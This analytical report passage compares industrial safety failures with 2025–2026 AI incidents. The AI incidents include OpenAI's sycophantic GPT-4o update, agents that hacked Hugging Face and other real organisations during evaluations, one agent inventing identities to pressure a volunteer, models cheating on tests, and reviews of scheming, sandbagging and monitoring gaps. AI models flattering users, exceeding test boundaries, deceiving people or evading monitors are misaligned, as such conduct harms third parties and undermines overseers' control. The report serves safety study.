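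Boeing had also changed MCAS during development. The system was originally meant for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not learn about the wider speed range until after the first crash, so it had based its decision on a much milder system than the one airlines received.

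An international panel of aviation authorities examined the approval in 2019. According to AIN (2019), an aviation news service, the panel found that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS because it had "limited involvement" and poor awareness of the system. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing the delegated work. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design. The aircraft had formally been through an independent review, but some of the reviewers were under pressure from their employer and others didn't know enough about what they were reviewing.

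A complete description of the final version of MCAS, sent to everyone who had relied on the earlier version, could have exposed the problem before the crashes. So could a simulator trial in which ordinary airline pilots faced the sensor failure and all its alarms without advance notice. AI developers also rely on untested assumptions about people, for example that staff will notice an alert and stop a misbehaving model in time. They can test this in the same way, with unannounced drills.

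Congress ordered a further review of Boeing in 2020, and in February 2024 an expert panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety (Koenig 2024, Associated Press). Employees who carried out delegated checks doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised this work to protect them, but the panel thought that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture* (2024) reports that the panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, and called Boeing's implementation of its safety culture "inadequate and confusing". The FAA accepted all the recommendations.

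The 2024 review's findings are weaker evidence about the aircraft's original approval than they may seem. The panel reviewed documents going back to 2009, but it interviewed staff years after the crashes, when Boeing had been through a long grounding and a reorganisation. The 2019 finding of undue pressure bears more directly on how the aircraft was certified. The 2024 review is better evidence that staff can still be afraid to speak up after a company rewrites its procedures in response to a disaster.

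### The problem with choosing cases that failed

People study these cases because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often bad management leads to disaster. Refineries that have had no accident don't get investigations like the Chemical Safety Board's, which interviewed 370 witnesses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 refineries ignore serious warnings, and three of those 300 explode within ten years while none of the other 700 do. Investigators will find ignored warnings after every explosion, even though 99% of the refineries that ignored warnings did not explode.

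Hindsight also makes old warnings look like predictions of a particular accident. Eight days before the explosion, Texas City's safety plan included a warning that someone was likely to be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. But 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years. At that rate, and if the deaths were independent, there was a 54% chance of at least one death in any 12 months and a 68% chance in any 18. The warning was reasonable and alarming, but someone could have written it from the refinery's record without foreseeing this explosion.

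Even investigators with full access can disagree about causes. The Chemical Safety Board blamed years of cost-cutting for leaving Texas City vulnerable. The Baker panel found that BP had not always provided adequate resources for process safety, but lacked the information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money to save costs.

The Baker panel partly addressed the selection problem by examining all five of BP's US refineries, including the four that hadn't exploded. It found material deficiencies in process safety at every one. This makes it less likely that investigators found problems at Texas City only because they knew about the explosion. It also means that an outsider couldn't have singled out Texas City by knowing which of the five refineries had such deficiencies. The panel didn't compare BP's refineries with those of other companies, although it believed that BP was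 not alone in relying too much on injury rates.

One of the four, Cherry Point in Washington State, is a counterexample. The panel praised its "very positive, open, and trusting environment", but the refinery still produced a misleading safety figure, apparently without anyone intending to deceive. BP's figures showed almost no overdue inspections there, while the panel's consultants found several overdue inspections of vessels and many of pipes.

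The Volkswagen case suffers less from this selection problem because the engineers chose the cars before anyone knew about the cheating. But the case still became famous because of what they found, and three cars can't show how common cheating was across the industry.

A single case can disprove a general rule. The Texas City refinery explosion showed that a company can have a low injury rate without having its explosion risks under control, and the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed that a car can pass a laboratory test without being clean on the road. Cases can also show how a failure happened, particularly when the evidence is a document written before anyone knew the outcome. They can't show how closely good results correlate with good organisations, because that would take a study of companies chosen without regard to whether they had failed. The same limit applies to publicised incidents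 at AI developers.

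## Failures of testing and release decisions at AI developers

AI developers have described several of their own failures in unusual detail, including what the tests found, who had doubts and how managers responded. No investigator with legal powers has yet published findings about AI developers comparable to those about the Texas City explosion.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

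OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what managers knew before the release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the in-house experts who had spent time talking to the model thought it "felt" slightly off.

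OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had discussed the risk and its own guidelines discouraged it. Such a test might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI mostly used its existing tests for deception and made-up facts to track progress. The tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users.

Managers at OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the experts' doubts, but launched it because users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI later described the decision as "the wrong call". In effect, managers gave good metrics more weight than expert judgement unless a blocking test failed.

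Those numbers were poor evidence about this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. Suppose one update in ten is too flattering, and users like 80% of the flattering updates and 70% of the sound ones. A good A/B test result then raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 10% to 11%. Suppose also that experts feel uneasy about 50% of flattering updates and 10% of sound ones, and that their reactions are independent of the users'. Their unease, though vague, would be much more informative than the A/B test, raising the chance from 11% to 39%.

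The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training, since both counted users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had started rewarding the model for those ratings, which probably made it more flattering.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is expert judgement and the A/B tests look good. The promise matters more than the new tests because it also covers faults that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour is some evidence that the company meant what it promised.

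### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. The models were working as agents, using software tools and choosing their own steps. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

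OpenAI had an automated system for monitoring models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The system covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it did not run on these tests. OpenAI had also removed other safeguards from the tests.

The technical report from OpenAI shows that staff had several earlier warnings:

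| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the hacking test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, security staff found an administrator-level break-in to an internal service and began repairs |
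| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had had a security incident |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

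Two weeks before the break-in, people at OpenAI had traced suspicious activity to the right test and seen the message board. But the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't realise that the board existed or that communication between agents mattered. They had the internal service repaired, and the tests restarted two days later. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after someone notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

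OpenAI acknowledges that it handled the early warnings poorly, though its two accounts, both published on August 26, differ slightly. It writes in the blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, and in the technical report that they "could have". Of the two, only the technical report includes the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but probably overstates the monitoring's effectiveness, because staff had improved it using what they learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the people who received one let the test continue.

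The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

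Some of these changes were still plans when OpenAI announced them, but the company had already paused some training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

The test was also badly suited to the models. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Impossible tasks are a poor measure of a model's ability, and here they gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

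### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the models' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

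Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. They looked mostly at July 7 to 13, although OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Their report is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't explain why staff let the test continue on June 27.

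Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI redacted some information about how the main model was trained and used, which would be relevant to judging the company's process controls.

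### Anthropic's changing account

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Staff began the review and stopped all hacking tests on July 23. By the next day, they had found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems.

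An outside company, Irregular, supplied the exercises. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. It had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch rare, serious faults, though it may be adequate for estimating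 how often common ones occur.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The company was also cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, still blames a failure of operational security but adds two alignment problems: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

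Anthropic's full assessment, published in September, was more critical still. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. When staff reran parts of the most serious case of misbehaviour, which involved Mythos 5, the model usually continued even when the prompts made it clearer that the target was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model kept attacking in most reruns of its own case, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

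Anthropic reached these less favourable conclusions largely by studying the same runs more carefully. It says the July account had weaknesses because the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is a reasonable excuse. But anyone who read only that account would have thought that better coordination with a supplier would solve most of the problem.

The first search had also missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. They then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts, which found all four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that missed half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

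Anthropic now requires outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is closed, check that the tasks can be solved, state which systems are off limits and monitor the test as it runs. Anthropic's new real-time monitors reliably caught the known cases. But another new monitor, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the targets as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

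Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. In a later simulation based on the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company had never run an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

### A public evaluator with the same problem

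Commercial pressure can't fully explain these failures, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no models to sell, had a similar one. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

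In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the tests. Its general security monitoring detected the activity about three days after it began, and staff stopped the tests within roughly an hour.

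The unauthorised actions began on July 25, four days after OpenAI announced its own incident. That was enough time to reconsider internet access, though perhaps not to build new monitoring. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, so someone closely watching even a modest number of them might well have noticed. However, the runs were not independent, because some agents found instructions that an earlier one had left.

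AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding real-time monitoring. It is also adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended, because errors in some of its instructions had led agents to think some tasks couldn't be. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all concluded that impossible tasks had contributed to their incidents or made such behaviour more likely.

### Errors that weaken earlier results

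Some errors that developers have disclosed also weaken their earlier test results. In its August 31 account, Anthropic said it had accidentally trained on models' chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Evaluators use the chain of thought to judge whether a model is being deceptive or has recognised a test, so their conclusions about any affected model are less reliable.

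Anthropic also found faults in its training environments, the tasks on which models practise and earn rewards. By spring 2026, staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. The company froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. In some cases, automated monitors had already flagged an environment, but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false positive. OpenAI's June 27 alert was also a valid warning that people discounted.

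Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what such faults can do. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it behaved much worse than it had before this training. The experiment is unusually direct evidence that a failure of process controls can make a model more dangerous. But a model trained only on flawed tasks is exposed to them much more than a normal one, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the faults did to Anthropic's released models.

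Anthropic disclosed in its August 14 Risk Report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even a good test of the filters couldn't have revealed this, because someone had to check where the company was using them.

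Models can also invalidate a test by cheating. Fortune (2026) reports that METR couldn't confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during the training of the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it discovered this only when staff reviewed the records after the incident.

### Weak organisations or candid ones

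These incidents can be read as a sign of weak organisations. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case strengthens this criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months.

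The companies also had reason to expect trouble. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all contributed information to the report.

Disclosure can also be read as a sign of a working organisation. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic might have been able to keep them secret. It published them anyway, then corrected its account in ways that made it look worse. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but it did publish the embarrassing decision of June 27.

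Whether a developer has disclosed an incident may, by itself, reveal very little about how careful it is. Suppose 20% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones have a serious incident in a given year. Careful developers find and publish three-quarters of theirs, and careless ones a quarter. In both groups, 15% of developers disclose an incident, so outsiders can't tell the groups apart by whether a developer has disclosed one. But 45% of careless developers have an undisclosed incident, compared with 5% of careful ones. If outsiders are equally likely to expose these incidents in either group, exposure is strong evidence of carelessness.

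How each incident came to light is therefore more informative than the fact that it became public:

| Incident | Time until the organisation noticed | How it noticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 2 days after the full release | Monitoring of early use |
| Hugging Face break-in | 9 days after the break-in began | A security alert, after Hugging Face had announced the attack |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | About 3 months for the earliest | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
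| Anthropic's fourth incident | About 7 months | Collecting transcripts for outside reviewers |
| AISI incident | About 3 days | General security monitoring |

On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic were poor at monitoring their own hacking tests but better at investigating once they knew something was wrong. Anthropic deserves more credit for candour, since its victims hadn't exposed it, but it was much slower to notice the problem. Detection times aren't a fair way to rank the developers, because flattery by a chatbot is easier to notice than a few bad runs among 141,006.

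Both companies had the top grade for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, so an outsider would have had no warning from either company's reputation for testing. The index's evidence predates the disclosures about hacking tests, and none of its risk assessment indicators covers how developers contain or monitor their own tests.

### The response from regulators

In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These inquiries could produce internal records that the METR and Redwood investigators had no mandate to examine.

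Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

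Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a stage of development when models have fewer safeguards than the public versions.

Investigating only the companies that disclose incidents would also give other developers a reason not to look for incidents of their own. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking every large developer for the same records, including those showing how it monitors its tests and how many past runs it has searched.

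## Reviews of developers' safety arguments

Investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, but outsiders can do some of the same work beforehand if a developer publishes its full argument that a model is safe. They can then check the assumptions that connect the test scores to that conclusion. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published such arguments, and outside reviewers have examined them in detail.

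### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer didn't intend. They argued that a misaligned model used inside the company could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, so that it could get past the company's oversight, and had basic situational awareness, meaning it could work out and use facts about its own deployment. They ran five stealth tests and 11 situational-awareness tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm through scheming.

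The conclusion holds if the model lacks either ability, but this gives a smaller margin of safety than it seems to, because a model that deliberately scored low, known as sandbagging, would spoil both the stealth tests and the awareness tests. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of being wrong about the model. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. Even a 5% chance of sandbagging raises the total to about 6%.

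*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months, with six reviewers each working roughly a day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter a developer's bias towards its own argument. Their review is therefore probably better at finding gaps than at judging how much each one matters. Bloomfield also helped develop the review method and had already argued, with Rushby, that black-box tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. The review therefore isn't independent support for that view.

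Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for making a clear claim about what the model couldn't do, which avoids the harder problem of proving that it has good aims. They also praised DeepMind for designing thoughtful tests, publishing them for others to use, and listing many of the objections to its own argument. They thought the argument was unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model.

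### What the tests could support

Two of the reviewers judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. They used the reasoning behind likelihood ratios but gave grades instead of numbers, because the numbers would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
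| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the situational-awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The evidence is moderate for most narrow claims about the tests and weak for the claims that matter in deployment. For example, a model might understand its situation but fail a test because it is bad at using software tools. The deployed system may also have memory, extra tools and background documents that give it information it lacked in the test.

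Nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests were much alike, because they measured whether the model could notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. In one, which DeepMind calls "Max Tokens", the model has to change the settings that limit how much it can write at a time to produce a longer answer. The other two tests involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests.

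This greatly affects the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model that lacks situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as one that has it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by about 2,000, but three would multiply them by only 8.

Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. In one, the model had to hide evidence of its actions, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. In a test of sabotaging decisions, models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without detection, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the claim. But that result may reflect persuasive ability more than stealth.

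Barrett and colleagues also doubt that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. They cite two software failures that involved no need for concealment: a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a 2012 error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

These are good counterexamples to the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. They are weaker against its narrower argument about scheming, because checks that miss honest mistakes might still catch sabotage. However, a saboteur could disguise an attack as a mistake. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers chose for severe harm.

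### Whether the argument informed a release

The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. They listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case. But the September 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described the company's misalignment thresholds as exploratory and did not tie them to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

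Barrett and colleagues judged the argument by the standards for a deployment decision, which affects how much weight their criticism deserves. For instance, they objected that it included no numerical targets for reducing risk. That omission would be serious in a case for releasing a model but minor in a research paper about new tests.

DeepMind did rely on the argument later. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) discloses that outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. DeepMind's own experts accepted that this might affect users, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. So DeepMind discounted a worrying result using tests that had no formal role in accepting risk. This makes the reviewers' high standard more reasonable, at least for the later model.

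The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives stealth and situational awareness a more formal role. Once a model reaches a set level of these abilities, DeepMind will periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk internal uses.

Outsiders can only review what a developer publishes. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, DeepMind gave only a quick summary of its safety framework tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, too little for this kind of outside review.

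### Four gaps in an argument built on tests

Barrett and colleagues argue that product tests alone can't justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm. They identify gaps in DeepMind's published safety argument on change control, the integrity of the testing apparatus, governance, and culture and competence, and say that any one of these gaps is enough to undermine confidence. They show that DeepMind left these safeguards out of its argument, but not that it lacks them.

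Reviewers concerned about change control rightly note that results for one version of a model don't guarantee anything about the next, but results from a nearly identical version are still evidence. DeepMind ran the stealth and awareness tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then used general capability tests to conclude that the final version wasn't materially different.

General capability tests could miss a change in how a model tends to behave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 models, although Gemini 3 Pro scored broadly the same as its predecessors on DeepMind's stealth and awareness tests. Because this increase is between generations, it doesn't show that the final Gemini 3 Pro behaved differently from the tested version. DeepMind could resolve most of this uncertainty by testing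 the exact version it releases, but outsiders would still need a record showing that the tested and released versions matched.

The testing apparatus can fail through ordinary faults or because a model tampers with it. Faults are common, and OpenAI's misconfigured health benchmark is one example. Tampering is more speculative. The reviewers gave no example of it, and rated the ways in which a model might undermine DeepMind's safety systems as low to moderate in plausibility. A model that could secretly alter its own tests would already have some of the stealth those tests were meant to detect. Independent testers could address much of this problem by running DeepMind's published tests on their own equipment, but this would add more product evidence and wouldn't rule out sandbagging.

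The governance premise applies most strongly to this argument, because DeepMind assumed that its staff would oversee the model at least as well as companies oversee human employees. If managers later relaxed that oversight to save money, a model would need less stealth to cause harm, and the same test scores would be less reassuring. DeepMind itself had acknowledged this economic pressure. Its April framework has only one paragraph on governance, which mentions safety reviews and escalation but doesn't say who can stop a release. An argument that a model couldn't cause harm even without supervision would depend much less on governance.

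The premise about culture and competence is the least convincing reason to reject the argument. Barrett and colleagues point to DeepMind's admissions that its human comparison scores deserved "a pinch of salt" and that its thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary", and say that proper checks on competence should have caught such problems. But Phuong and colleagues noticed and disclosed these problems, which suggests both competence and candour. Outsiders can also check a published test without knowing about the developer's culture, though they do need to know about it for things they can't check, such as whether staff would speak up if they found a mistake after publication.

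The reviewers also cite established practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, where product testing alone is never enough. This precedent deserves some weight, but researchers have little direct evidence of how much the required processes improve safety, as the dispute over software standards showed.

### When one gap is enough

Whether a single gap should stop a deployment depends on how much damage a hidden fault could cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that poor change control has hidden a serious fault. If the fault would cost $10,000 before staff restored the old version, the expected loss is $500, and waiting for better records may not be worthwhile. If it would cause $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $50 million, and the developer should get the records first. If each of the four gaps independently has a 5% chance of hiding a fault, the chance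 of at least one hidden fault is about 19%.

Barrett and colleagues would probably accept this reasoning, because they say a safety case's rigour should match how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach and how easily someone could control it. They also limit their argument to systems capable of severe harm, which is a difficulty here because DeepMind was trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not such a system.

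The reviewers avoid this problem by considering what could happen if DeepMind were wrong. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain products with billions of users. At that scale, it is reasonable to treat any one of the four gaps as enough reason to ask for more evidence. That standard is too strict for a short trial with a few trusted testers and no access to important systems.

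Under its April framework, DeepMind can skip its assessment of dangerous capabilities for a low-risk external release if the appropriate internal body accepts the remaining risk. That body's judgement then replaces much of the evidence about the product itself. If it wrongly classifies a release as low-risk, nobody may have run the tests that would reveal the mistake.

### METR's access to Anthropic

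METR has had much more access to Anthropic than Barrett and colleagues had to DeepMind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not completely negligible. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* calls this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model, although DeepMind had published one five months earlier.

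METR reviewed that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6:

| | DeepMind review | METR, October 2025 | METR, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3 months, part-time | About 10 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| Private evidence | A clarification of the main claim | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written assurances, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
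| Conclusion | Important gaps in the argument | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| Developer's control over publication | Could comment on a draft | Could review for confidential information | Could redact or veto |

METR's access led to an important correction in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, including that training had not taught the model to make its chain of thought look harmless. Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

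No test score would have revealed this, yet it affected how far anyone could rely on the model's written reasoning as evidence of its aims. This case supports Barrett and colleagues' argument better than their comparison with other industries does, because a question about the process changed how much a product test could show.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. One interview is a very limited check, though asking employees separately is a good way to find out whether a company's official answers match what its staff believe.

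METR had three significant objections to Anthropic's final report, down from six to an earlier version. It thought the model might learn to hide bad aims without writing anything revealing, and might recognise tests without saying so. It also thought Anthropic hadn't explained how hard some kinds of sabotage would be. None of these objections changed METR's view that the overall risk was low.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR's review and a separate internal one, but did not accept every concern. They say the process led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen and to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be easier to trust and monitor.

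### The Opus 4.6 review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk but had two major objections. METR thought that Anthropic's tests might miss bad behaviour, partly because the model could recognise the tests, and that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own.

Anthropic's main evidence for that limit was a survey in which none of 16 staff members thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. But five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after someone followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that they had felt pressured to change their answers. Anthropic would have had better evidence if it had also asked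 some of the other 11 to reconsider.

Anthropic also told METR privately about problems with an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) keeps both major objections. The shorter list shows that Anthropic had improved its argument without changing the model. METR published both versions of its review so that readers could see what had changed, and METR (2026) did the same in May when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about models that automate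 AI research.

METR's agreement in the March review is somewhat weaker evidence because Anthropic could have vetoed a harsher review. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR reports that the only redaction reworded one minor objection, and says it wants to end general vetoes.

METR reached more favourable conclusions than Barrett and colleagues, partly because the two groups asked different questions. METR estimated the size of the risk using everything it knew about the model, so it could agree with Anthropic even where it found the reasoning weak. Barrett and colleagues asked whether DeepMind's argument was strong enough to justify deployment, and did not try to show that the model would cause harm.

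METR (2026) says in its summary that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence wasn't available when Anthropic released the model, so the review couldn't have guided the original release. METR's conclusion also relied partly on Anthropic and others noticing any incidents.

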